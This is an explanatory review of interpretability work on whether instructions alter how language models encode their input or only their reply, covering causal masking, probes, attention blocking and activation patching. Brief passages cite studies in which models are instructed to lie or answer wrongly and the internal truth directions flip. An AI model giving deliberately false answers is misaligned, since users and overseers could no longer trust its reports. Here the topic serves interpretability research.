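# Do instructions change how a language model reads its input, or only what it answers?

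## What the question means and how a model reads a prompt

A large language model is a program that continues text, and people direct it by including plain-language instructions in that text. The right answer about a passage can depend on the instruction. Take the sentence "Ali, who is 35 years older than Wei, is Wei's child." If a user asks whether the sentence is grammatical, the right answer is yes, but if the user asks whether it is plausible, the right answer is no. A model that answers both questions correctly has computed something different in the two runs, but it isn't obvious where the difference begins. The instruction may change how the model represents the sentence while reading it, so that the model represents the clash between the ages and the family relation more strongly when the question is about plausibility. Or the model may form much the same representation either way,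 and the instruction may affect only which part of it the model uses in its answer.

Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026) studied this in three families of open models, using test items that include a version of the Ali sentence. In *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, they concluded that instructions act mainly on the reply. The difference matters for fixing a model that answers wrongly. They suggest changes to training if the relevant information never formed, but think adjustments at generation time could be enough if it formed and did not reach the reply.

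Part of the answer needs no experiment at all, because it follows from how these models work.

### From text to vectors

The models discussed here are decoder-only transformers, the standard design for large language models. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe them in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*. Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model looks up a vector, a list of numbers learned in training, and combines it with information about the token's position in the sequence. These vectors had 512 entries in the original transformer and have many more in large models.

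Each vector then passes through a stack of layers, 12 in some small models and 96 or more in large ones. A layer computes something from the vector at a position and adds the result to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream, and every token position has its own. Researchers call the vector at a position after a given layer the token's representation at that layer. A model with 32 layers that reads a prompt of 40 tokens produces 1,280 representations.

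Most of a layer's computation handles each token separately. Only attention brings in information from other tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel. Elhage and colleagues describe a head's basic action as moving information from the stream of one token into the stream of another.

It does so in three steps. The head computes a query vector qᵢ for the token at position i, and a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ for each token j that it might draw on. It then scores each pair by how well query and key match:

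sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. Finally a function called the softmax turns the scores into positive weights αᵢⱼ that add up to one, and the head takes the weighted sum of the values:

αᵢ₁v₁ + αᵢ₂v₂ + … + αᵢᵢvᵢ

The sum stops at i because a language model learns by predicting the next token, and this training would be useless if the model could already see that token. A causal mask therefore sets the score to minus infinity for every position after i, and the softmax turns that score into a weight of exactly zero. As a result, each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

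After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The new token gets its own column of vectors, which can draw on the whole prompt.

### What the order of a prompt settles in advance

Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, put the effect of the mask in one line:

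hₜ = f(x₁, …, xₜ)

The representation h at position t depends only on the tokens up to t. If the prompt opens with the Ali sentence and the instruction comes after it, then at every layer the vectors at the sentence are the same whether the instruction asks about grammar or plausibility. Computation at later positions can use those vectors but can't change them, so the instruction can affect only the computation at its own tokens and those after it.

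If the instruction comes first, it almost has to affect how the model represents the sentence. The softmax gives every permitted token a weight above zero, so each word of the sentence takes in at least a little of the instruction, and two different instructions will produce slightly different representations. The mask doesn't determine whether that difference is large, what information it contains, or whether it is useful.

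| Order of the prompt | What the tokens of the text can draw on | What the tokens of the reply can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction, then text | The instruction and earlier parts of the text | Everything before them |
| Text, then instruction | Earlier parts of the text only | Everything before them |
| Text, instruction, text again | First copy: earlier parts of the text only. Second copy: the first copy, the instruction and earlier parts of the second copy | Everything before them |

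Models can follow an instruction that comes after the text, too late to affect how they read it. Waldis and colleagues gave models short texts with yes-or-no questions about them and counted the replies that matched the expected word exactly. Across all tasks and models, about 66% of replies matched when the instruction came first and about 63% when the text came first, so these models could do most of what they did on these tasks without an early instruction.

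Order can matter far more than that. Ok and Lee tested 21 decoder-only models on multiple-choice reading comprehension. The models averaged 69.3% correct when the passage came before the question and answer options, but 54.5% when it came after them, hardly better than with no passage. They could still repeat the options about 95% of the time, so forgetting the options doesn't explain the drop. Ok and Lee favour the explanation that the model encodes the options before it has seen any evidence, and so has to do all the matching of evidence to options in the last step before the answer.

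Their comparison with other designs mostly supports this. Flan-T5 models, which read the prompt without a causal mask, showed a gap of only 2.3 points. Dream, which generates text by gradual denoising and lets tokens within a block draw on each other in both directions, showed almost none. FalconMamba-7B, which doesn't use attention but still works strictly from left to right, showed a gap of 18.5 points. BERT and its relatives also showed no gap, but this is weak evidence because those models score near chance on the task, so their accuracy could hardly drop.

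These experiments show that left-to-right models can perform much worse when they encode a text before they have the material that bears on it. They don't show that instructions need to come first, because the prompts moved a passage full of evidence, and an instruction to judge grammar adds no evidence about the sentence. Whether an instruction also counts as material that bears on the text is still an open question.

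Giving the model the text twice is one way to get around the mask. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, repeated the whole prompt for seven widely used models, without letting them reason before answering. Accuracy rose significantly in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and fell significantly in none. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not improve accuracy. In one test, which gives the model a list of 50 names and then asks for the 25th, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21% to 97%. The second copy of the list comes after the request, so the model can use the request when it encodes those names. This is consistent with the idea that instructions help reading, but it doesn't isolate that effect, because the model can also use the complete list when it encodes each name in the second copy, which might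 help whatever the request was. A later method, *PARTREP* (2026), repeats only a few selected tokens and reports that the accuracy gains remain.

### Processing and production

To ask where an instruction takes effect, we can divide the tokens in a run into three groups. Instruction tokens set the task, sample tokens are the text the instruction applies to (here, the sentence about Ali and Wei), and output tokens are the model's reply. Waldis and colleagues define two stages by token position. Processing is the computation at the sample tokens, which stands in for reading the input, and production is the computation at the output tokens, which stands in for forming the reply.

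The two words come from the psychology of language. Psychologists such as Dell and Levelt describe production in stages. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) says that a speaker first forms a message without words, then picks out a concept in it to put into words. Waldis and colleagues cite work by Monsell, by Brass and colleagues, and by Miller and Cohen on the effect of instructions. According to these theories, an instruction puts a person into a *task set*, a state of readiness that guides both comprehension and response. Someone who expects to judge grammar pays attention to the form of the words while reading, and the same task set later governs what they include in their answer.

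If that is right, instructions affect both comprehension and production in people, and a model in which they affect mainly production is different in kind. But Waldis and colleagues take the claim about people from the literature. They tested no people themselves, so they have no human results to compare with the models' results. They also use the two stages as a way of looking at a model's computation and don't claim that the model implements them as a brain might. A transformer has no separate part for comprehension, because the same layers with the same weights process both the prompt and the reply.

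The split by position is therefore only an approximation, and it can be wrong in both directions. The model may already be preparing its reply at the sample tokens. Training rewards it at every position for predicting what comes next, and Jurafsky and Martin note that the early layers mostly represent the current token, while the highest layers usually represent the following one. Waldis and colleagues acknowledge that the upper layers at sample tokens do some of the work of preparing the output. An effect of the instruction in those layers could therefore be an effect on the reply, even though it appears at the sample tokens.

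How far ahead a model prepares its reply seems to depend on the task. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, found that representations of the prompt already carry features of the whole reply, including its length and the multiple-choice answer at its end. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) studied models generating random items one after another. At each item, the early and middle layers reflected the current token and the later layers reflected upcoming ones, though the effect faded quickly with distance. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that in ordinary text, a simple classifier could learn almost nothing specific about the token eight places ahead from the representations in three models. One might expect a model to prepare further ahead when the prompt demands a yes or a no, at least when the instruction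 comes first. When the instruction comes last, the model processes the sample tokens before the question appears, so they cannot prepare a reply to it.

A good deal of reading can also happen at the output tokens, which draw directly on the sample tokens. A model that reasons at length before answering can go back over the text at many positions with the instruction in view. When Ok and Lee asked models to think step by step, the penalty for putting the passage last shrank from 14.7 points to 7.5. Leviathan and colleagues found that doubling the prompt made little difference once models reasoned, and observed that reasoning models often learn to restate parts of the request on their own. A restated sentence consists of output tokens, so it counts as production by the definition, although in any ordinary sense the model is reading the sentence again. The tasks Waldis and colleagues used avoid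 this difficulty because each reply is a single word.

The model chooses the first word of its reply from the vector at the last token of the prompt, one position before the first output token. For a one-word reply, the entire choice happens at that position. Anyone reporting a measurement "at the output" therefore has to specify which of the two positions they mean.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

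"Instructions change how a model reads" can mean at least three things:

1. The instruction changes how accurately one can recover the correct answer from the sample tokens.
2. The instruction changes the representations at the sample tokens in any way at all.
3. The change at the sample tokens makes a difference to the reply.

When the instruction comes after the text, the argument from the mask shows that all three are false. When it comes first, some can be true while others are false. The representations almost certainly change somehow, because every sample token takes in a little of the instruction. But suppose the change only labels each word of the Ali sentence as part of a question about plausibility. One could then tell from the sample tokens which instruction the model had received, but the sentence's implausibility would be no easier to detect than before. The central result of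 Waldis and colleagues, that information at the sample tokens stays stable, is compatible with such a label because it concerns recovery of the correct answer.

Whether such a change affects the reply is a separate question. A label of this kind could be important if the output tokens use it to find the right information, even though it adds nothing to what one can learn about the sentence. A change that makes the correct answer easier to recover could have no effect on the reply if nothing later in the run uses it. Evidence for one of the claims is therefore weak evidence for the others, and a fair amount of the apparent disagreement in this literature comes from studies that test different claims.

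Researchers have three main tools for telling these claims apart, each with weaknesses. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property, such as the correct answer or which instruction was given, from the model's representations, so it bears on the first two claims. In attention blocking, researchers extend the mask so that chosen tokens can't draw on certain earlier ones, then compare the reply with that of an unaltered run. Ok and Lee used it to cut the answer options off from a passage that came before them, and accuracy fell from 69.3% to 42.5%. That is well below the score with the passage last, which suggests that the cut did some damage beyond hiding the passage. Activation patching copies a representation from one run into the matching place in another to see what it causes. When Ok and Lee copied the options' representations from runs with the passage first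 into runs with the passage last, accuracy rose by six points.

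## What probes, blocked attention and patching can each show

Each of these tools produces a number, such as a probe's accuracy or the drop in correct replies after attention is blocked. Inferring from that number how the model reads its input requires an argument, which can be wrong even if the measurement is sound.

### What a probe's accuracy measures

To probe a model, researchers run it on many texts for which they know the right judgement and record its representations. They then train a classifier f to map each representation h to the judgement y:

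f: h ↦ y

Training changes only the classifier, not the model. In the Ali example, h might come from the sentence after layer 15, and y would be "plausible" or "implausible". A sentence has many tokens but the classifier takes one vector, so Waldis and colleagues average the vectors over the sample tokens, and separately over the output tokens. The probe's score is its accuracy on texts outside its training set.

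For a yes-or-no judgement, a linear probe computes w · h + b, where w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant, and answers yes if the result is positive. Researchers keep the probe this simple because a more powerful one might learn to work out the answer itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that a sufficiently powerful classifier with enough examples can learn any task from a representation that preserves the whole input. A linear probe can compute much less, so its success is better evidence that the model has already made the answer easy to find. Failure is weaker evidence that the answer is absent, because the model may encode it in a way that no weighted sum can recover. Waldis and colleagues therefore treat their accuracies as a lower bound.

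Even simple probes can memorise, and Hewitt and Liang devised *control tasks* to measure how much. They started from part-of-speech tagging, where the probe assigns each word one of 45 tags such as noun or adjective. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept in every sentence. The tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The gap between the two scores is the probe's *selectivity*:

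selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but their selectivities are 26.0 and 4.5, so the extra layer mostly added capacity to memorise. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe was relying on word identity, which is easier to recover from the first layer. Comparisons between layers or token positions that rest on a point or so of accuracy have the same problem.

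*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a check on probes, but the check has had critics from early on. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that fixed random tags make a task unlike language. A word such as "love" has to be either a noun everywhere or a verb everywhere, and a probe can do no better than memorise the tags and guess for unfamiliar words. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.48% on a control task, which would have made it the least selective of those compared, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't contain what a random task requires. If a representation makes word identity easy to recover, it also makes random tags easy to learn, whatever the probe.

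A control is also useful only if it mimics a shortcut the probe could take. The original control was designed for labels on single words, so it doesn't carry over directly to judgements about whole sentences. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses newly designed controls for probes that predict whether a representation taken from a chain of reasoning will produce the right answer when copied into another run. Representations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives every representation at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes at the layers studied did better than their counterparts trained on the shuffled labels.

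Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead measure how much effort it takes to predict the labels. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the right label a probability p, an efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for that label, so confident correct predictions take few bits. Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to get it to him.

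In the *online code*, Alice sends a first block of labels at full price. Both of them train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next, then retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. With K possible labels, t₁ labels in the first block and S blocks in total, the length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i+1), for i from 1 to S − 1

where pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the labels in the next one.

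This measure can distinguish between probes that are equally accurate. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels, which take one bit each to encode without a probe. If 100 examples are enough to train a probe that gives every right label a probability of 0.9, the other 900 labels take 0.15 bits each, and the total is about 237 bits. If the probe needs 500 examples to reach the same probability, the total is about 576 bits. Both probes end up with perfect accuracy, but the larger total reflects how much harder the second pattern was to find.

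Voita and Titov also tried a *variational code*, which explicitly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, and it gave similar results to the online code. In ELMo's lowest layer, where vectors don't yet reflect context, the online code took 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. By accuracy alone, the probe did better on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), which would suggest that ELMo encodes noise better than grammar. Across ten probe designs, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly eight times and code length never did.

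Waldis and colleagues ran both kinds of check. They report high selectivity, and code lengths that follow the same pattern across layers as accuracy. Probes with one or two hidden layers gave similar results to linear ones, and 100 to 200 examples were enough to show the pattern. So their probes are unlikely to have simply memorised the answers. But these checks test only whether the information is in the representation, which can contain information the model never uses.

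### Recoverable information can go unused

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) demonstrated this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using for some of them only sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. They then probed for tense using other sentences. For a network that adds up word vectors, the probe scored 82.2% after past-tense-only training and 82.4% after training with varied tenses. Much of this accuracy came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, accuracy on tense fell from 83.7% to 60.1%, still above the 50% baseline.

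These networks are far simpler than current models, but the same reasoning applies. Tense, grammaticality and plausibility help predict many kinds of text, so a model trained to do that may represent them whatever the current instruction is. Finding that the sample tokens encode the plausibility of the Ali sentence is therefore weak evidence that the model will use it in its reply.

To test whether a model uses a property it encodes, researchers have to change something and see how the model's behaviour responds. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes one approach, from Elazar and colleagues. They used a probe to find the direction that encodes a property, removed that direction from the model's representations and measured how much its performance changed.

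In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer wrongly when judging whether factual statements were true. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a representation as a sum of learned directions called features. They ranked the features by how closely each lined up with the weights of a truth probe, and again by how strongly each affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings.

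Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random ones about 1%, yet removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's output much more than removing the shared ones did. The exact ratio deserves little weight, because the gap narrowed when the features were chosen on one half of the data and tested on the other: removing shared features then changed 12.2% of the answers, and removing probe-only features changed 8.5%. The test also covers only one layer of one model. Still, in this case much of what the probe responded to clearly had little effect on the reply.

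The opposite mismatch also occurs. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the tokens covering the objects influence the model's count, even though a probe can recover the count from them only weakly. By the final layer, a probe can easily recover the count from these tokens, but they no longer influence the model's count.

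In a decoder-only language model, the final representations at the sample tokens can't affect the reply, because no attention comes after the last layer. This is true even when a probe can accurately recover the answer from them.

Accuracy is also a poor guide to how much a property contributes to a representation. In Shen, Bentum and colleagues' (2026) *Beyond Decodability*, probes on a speech model identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. These scores have no common scale, so they don't show that the speaker's identity shapes the representation more. A probe may also succeed through a correlated property. For example, a probe for nouns may be detecting a particular word that is nearly always a noun. Shen and colleagues propose to predict the representation from a set of known properties, then leave out one property at a time and measure how much worse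 the prediction gets. This could show how much of a sample token's vector depends on the instruction and how much on the sentence. Like ordinary probing, the method is observational and can't show what the model uses.

### Equal accuracy from different representations

A probe can also fail to detect a change in the representations it is applied to. Suppose a model represents each statement as a point in two dimensions. Under instruction A, true statements are at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0). Under instruction B, the positions are swapped.

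A probe trained under A learns the weights w = (1, 0), so it answers "true" when the first coordinate is positive, and it scores 100%. A new probe trained under B learns w = (−1, 0) and also scores 100%. Comparing only these two scores would miss the change between A and B. The change shows up when we apply the probe from A to the points under B. A true statement at (−1, 0) gives w · h = −1, so the probe classifies it as false, and its score across all statements is 0%.

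We can also compare the directions themselves. The line from the false point to the true one is (2, 0) under A and (−2, 0) under B. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Here it is

(2 × −2) / (2 × 2) = −1

Next, suppose the instruction turns the arrangement by 90 degrees, so that true statements sit at (0, 1) and false ones at (0, −1). A retrained probe again scores 100%, and its cosine with the probe from A is 0. The probe from A gets w · h = 0 for every statement, so it cannot separate true statements from false ones and scores 50% if half of them are true.

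The table adds two cases in which the instruction moves all the points by the same amount.

| Effect of the new instruction | True, false | Retrained probe | Probe from A | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps the positions | (−1, 0), (1, 0) | 100% | 0% | −1 |
| Turns them by 90 degrees | (0, 1), (0, −1) | 100% | 50% | 0 |
| Adds (0, 5) to every point | (1, 5), (−1, 5) | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Adds (3, 0) to every point | (4, 0), (2, 0) | 100% | 50% | 1 |

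The retrained probe scores 100% in every row, so its accuracy can stay the same even when the representation changes a lot. Transfer reveals more, but its scores also need careful interpretation. A score of 0% means that the distinction is fully intact with its sign reversed. A score of 50% could come from a turn or from a shift that pushes every point to the same side of the boundary, and the cosine is needed to tell these apart. Even a score of 100% doesn't rule out a turn. In this noiseless example, the probe from A would still score 100% after a turn of 60 degrees, because true statements would keep a positive first coordinate. Adding (0, 5) changes neither transfer nor the cosine, although a single point would be enough to identify the instruction. This is the pure label from the previous section, and only a probe trained to identify the instruction would detect it.

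Training one probe on data from both conditions gives different results again. If changing the instruction swaps the positions of true and false statements, each position holds true statements under one instruction and false ones under the other, so no probe can beat 50% without knowing the instruction. If it instead rotates the positions by 90 degrees, a probe can classify every statement correctly by adding the two coordinates and checking the sign. A study therefore has to state whether it retrained its probes for each condition, transferred them from one condition to the other, or pooled the data.

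This happens in real models. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, found that directions for true and false nearly reversed under an instruction to lie, while classifiers trained separately in each condition stayed accurate. Waldis and colleagues compare probe accuracy across prompts, and their method description doesn't mention applying a probe trained under one prompt to another. Their results therefore bear on how much answer information the sample tokens hold, but don't establish that the model encodes it the same way under each prompt.

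### Blocking attention

Because attention blocking changes the run itself, it can support conclusions about cause that a probe can't.

Waldis and colleagues made two such cuts, both in prompts that put the instruction first. The full cut stops every later token from drawing on the instruction. The narrower cut matters most here because it stops only the sample tokens. The model has to encode the sample without the instruction, but its output tokens can still draw on the instruction. If its replies hardly change, it didn't need the instruction while reading the sample.

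That doesn't show that the unaltered model makes no use of the instruction's influence on the sample tokens. It might rely on that influence and fall back on the instruction itself when researchers block that route. To test whether the sample tokens can carry the instruction's effect by themselves, researchers would have to make the reverse cut, letting the sample tokens attend to the instruction but blocking later tokens from doing so. Neither of the two cuts does this.

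A cut also has to cover every layer and every path from the instruction to the sample. If researchers block attention in only the lower or upper half of the layers, information from the instruction can still reach the sample tokens in the other half. It can also pass through a line break or formatting marker between the instruction and the sample if the cut doesn't cover that token. Waldis and colleagues specify which tokens their cuts cover but not which layers, though presumably they blocked all of them. If a cut is incomplete, a small effect on the reply is little evidence that the model can do without the information it was meant to block.

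Large effects can also mislead because the attention weights at a token must still add up to one, so blocking attention to the instruction increases the other weights. If a head had placed 60% of its weight on the instruction, every remaining weight becomes two and a half times as large. The resulting mixtures of information may never have occurred in training, and some of the damage may come from them rather than from the missing instruction.

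The most obvious danger of hiding the instruction from the reply is that the model loses the answer format. An instruction usually tells the model both what to judge and how to reply, and the ones in these tests ask for only "yes" or "no". Without access to the instruction, the model may write "This sentence is implausible", and exact-match scoring will count this as an error even if the judgement is correct. Waldis and colleagues acknowledge that their full cut can't separate this problem from a real loss of information. A score far below chance is one warning sign. Randomly answering yes or no gets about half of a balanced set of questions right, so a score near zero usually means that the model has stopped giving yes-or-no answers.

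Researchers can guard against this by comparing the model's scores for "yes" and "no" directly instead of relying on a well-formed reply. They can also report how many replies have a valid form. Tiwari and colleagues interpreted a change in behaviour only if the model still answered "True" or "False", and in the experiments described above it always did. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) scored unaltered models separately for correct answers and for answers of the right type, so that a wrong colour still counted as following an instruction to name a colour. Measuring the second score before and after a cut would help show whether the model had lost the answer format or the ability to judge.

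### Patching activations

Patching changes the information passed between tokens but leaves the paths in place, whereas blocking removes a path. Researchers copy an activation from a source run into a target run, then compare the target run's reply before and after the patch.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues used patching to test whether a model gathers an instruction into a single position before it processes the query. In one task, the source run contains an instruction to give an adjective's opposite, followed by the adjective. The target run contains only a meaningless filler token and the same adjective, so nothing in the input indicates the task. They copied the representation of the instruction's last token into the filler's place and checked whether the right answer moved up among the model's candidates for the next word. Their main measure was the change in reciprocal rank, which is 1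 divided by the answer's position in that list. A move from tenth to second place raises the reciprocal rank from 0.1 to 0.5. They trusted this measure more than the answer's raw score, because copying in an unusually large vector can raise the scores of all words.

A common way to express the result is as a share of the difference between the two runs. If m is the chosen measure, then

effect = (m after patching − m in target run) / (m in source run − m in target run)

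An effect of zero means that the patch didn't change the score, and one means that it reproduced the source run's score. Ok and Lee's patch of the answer options recovered six points of a gap of nearly fifteen, an effect of about 0.4. The rest of the gap must depend on something they didn't copy, or on how that interacts with what they copied.

Patching an activation into a run that lacks a behaviour tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour, given everything else in the run. To test whether the behaviour depends on an activation, researchers can take a run that shows the behaviour and replace the activation with one from a run that has a different instruction or none.

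The restoring and disrupting tests can give opposite results for the same component. If a behaviour requires two components to be active together, restoring only one has no effect, while disrupting either one ruins the behaviour. If either component is sufficient, restoring one brings the whole behaviour back, while disrupting one has no effect because the other is sufficient. Someone who ran only the restoring test in the first case, or only the disrupting test in the second, would conclude that neither component matters.

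This is also why the effects of single components may not add up to their joint effect. In the first case, restoring either component alone has an effect of 0, but restoring both has an effect of 1. In the second, restoring either one or both has an effect of 1. Bigoulaeva and colleagues found the first pattern in instruction representations, where some pairs of layers had a larger joint effect than the sum of their separate effects. They conclude that testing components one at a time can underestimate a component whose influence depends on another.

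Patching groups of components is useful if there is another group to compare them with. Yang and colleagues copied average activations from runs with an instruction to lie into honest runs. Most attention heads had little effect when patched individually. Patching a handful of the most influential heads together produced most of the change in the answer, while patching the same number of randomly chosen heads produced almost none. Patching the influential heads also rotated the direction that separates true from false. Yang and colleagues do not conclude that this rotation causes the lie, because the same heads could cause both separately.

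A direct test on the Ali sentence would use two runs with the instruction first, one asking about grammar and the other about plausibility. Researchers would then copy the representations at the sentence's tokens from the plausibility run into the grammar run. If the reply stays "yes", the changes that the plausibility instruction made to those representations aren't enough to change the answer. If it becomes "no", the changes matter, but we still don't know what they consist of, because the patch copies everything the model represents at those tokens. It may have carried a clearer encoding of the clash between the ages and the family relation, a label for which question to answer, or an answer the model had already begun to prepare. Only the first is better reading in the ordinary sense. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to copy only part of the representation, or combine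 the patch with probes for the answer and for the instruction.

| Method | Question it answers | Typical misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Probe retrained under each instruction | Can a simple classifier recover the correct answer here? | Equal accuracy means an unchanged representation, or that the model uses the information |
| Probe transferred between instructions | Does the same boundary separate the answers under both? | Failed transfer means that the information is gone |
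| Attention blocking | Does the reply depend on this path between tokens? | A small effect means that the model never uses the path; a large one means that it lost the answer and not just the format |
| Patching to restore | Is this activation enough to bring the behaviour back in this run? | The behaviour normally depends on this activation alone |
| Patching to disrupt | Does the behaviour need this activation? | No effect means that the activation plays no part |

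## Probing for the correct answer in the input and in the reply

The main evidence that instructions act on the reply comes from linear probes. Waldis and colleagues trained probes under different prompts to recover the correct yes-or-no judgement about a text, using the sample tokens and the output tokens separately. They call the probe's accuracy task-specific information, though *answer information* is more exact because the probe's target is the right answer. Answer information hardly changed between prompts at the sample tokens but changed more at the output tokens, where it tended to be higher when the models answered better.

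The result for the sample tokens is fairly well supported if we interpret it narrowly. The result for the output tokens is harder to interpret, because the probe may partly be recovering the "yes" or "no" that the model has just written.

### Five tasks and three prompts

Waldis and colleagues took 5,000 items from each of five existing datasets and turned every item into a short text with a yes-or-no question.

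| Task | What the model has to judge | Text for "yes" / text for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Is the text grammatical? | "The patients care for Adam" / "The patient care for Adam" |
| StereoSet | Does it contain a stereotype? | "The strong mover carried the couch" / "The weak mover carried the couch" |
| oLMpics | Is the reasoning consistent? | "It was not manly, it was really unmanly" / "It was really manly, it was really unmanly" |
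| EWOK | Is it plausible, given common knowledge? | "Ali is 35 years older than Wei. Ali is Wei's parent" / the same with "child" |
| ToM | Does the last sentence fit the events before it? | Carter puts a banana in a green basket, and the last sentence places it there / in a red cupboard |

BLiMP and StereoSet already come with positive and negative examples. oLMpics was a multiple-choice test, so the researchers filled the blank in each question with either the right option or a wrong one. For EWOK, they combined sentence templates with matching or mismatching concepts. For ToM (theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe), they added a true or false final sentence to a story, although the banana example only requires keeping track of an object.

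Waldis and colleagues compared prompts with an instruction before the sample, prompts with an instruction after it, and prompts with no instruction, only four labelled examples followed by the sample. Each instruction explained the criterion and asked for only "yes" or "no". The researchers scored replies by exact match.

All three prompts set the same task. In the main comparison, no model judged a sentence's grammar in one run and its plausibility in another, so the study doesn't directly test the contrast that makes the Ali sentence a useful example. It makes a simpler comparison, measuring how much more answer information the sample tokens contain when the instruction comes before them than when it comes after. When the sample comes first, the causal mask keeps the instruction from affecting the sample tokens, so they show what the model encodes without an instruction.

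The main experiments used Llama-3.1, OLMo-2 and Qwen-2.5 at 7 or 8 billion parameters. Waldis and colleagues ran every probe 20 times, using five random seeds for each of four splits of the items into training and test sets. The whole study took more than half a million runs.

### Stable at the sample, variable at the output

Averaged across models, answer information at the sample tokens rose through the first half of the layers and peaked around layer 15. At the output tokens it peaked around layer 17. Waldis and colleagues interpret the gap as information moving from the sample to the output with a delay. The architecture would produce some delay anyway, since an output token can only draw on what the sample tokens held one layer earlier. The peaks also differed between model families, with Llama-3.1 and OLMo-2 peaking near the middle layers and Qwen-2.5 in the upper third. OLMo-2 held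 slightly more answer information than Llama-3.1 at the sample tokens and much less at the output tokens.

Across the three prompts, accuracy varied by at most 0.7 percentage points either way at the sample tokens and by at most 2.2 at the output tokens. These figures are averages over tasks and models, but accuracy was more stable at the sample tokens in each of the three families.

To relate answer information to behaviour, Waldis and colleagues used Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree. Take every possible pair of cases, and count the pairs that both measures put in the same order (C) and the pairs that they put in opposite orders (D). Leaving ties aside,

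τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Across models, tasks and prompts, τ between answer information at the output tokens and reply accuracy was 0.62, so the two measures ordered about 81% of pairs the same way. Answer information at the sample tokens had a τ of −0.15 with reply accuracy, ordering a little over 42% of pairs the same way, and was nearly unrelated to answer information at the output tokens (τ = 0.02).

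Overall accuracy differed by only about three points between prompts, but the models often got different items right. Replies to the two prompts with an instruction agreed on 77% of items. Replies to the prompt with examples agreed with those to the instruction-first prompt on 60% and with those to the sample-first prompt on 58%, and all three agreed on only 48%. If agreement here means that both replies were right or both were wrong, two unrelated sets of replies that were each 65% correct would agree on about 55% of items. This baseline is rough because some tasks are harder than others, but it suggests that replacing the instruction with examples greatly changed which items the models answered correctly.

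Large differences between tasks also cancelled out in the average. Replacing the instruction with four examples lowered accuracy by about 15 points on BLiMP and noticeably on StereoSet, but changed little on EWOK and oLMpics. On ToM, the examples worked best of all. Results also differed by model family. Qwen-2.5 did worst with examples, while Llama-3.1 and OLMo-2 did nearly as well with them as with an instruction.

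The same cancelling could make the sample tokens look more stable than they are, so Waldis and colleagues compared the probes' predictions item by item. Probes on the sample tokens mostly made the same prediction for an item whichever prompt the model had received, while predictions from probes on the output tokens agreed much less. The stability at the sample tokens is therefore unlikely to come from gains on some items offsetting losses on others.

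### The correlation with behaviour, task by task

Within each task, Waldis and colleagues also correlated the probes' results with behaviour at the level of individual items.

| Task | τ with behaviour, output tokens | τ with behaviour, sample tokens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWOK | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| oLMpics | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| StereoSet | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| BLiMP | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
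| ToM | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

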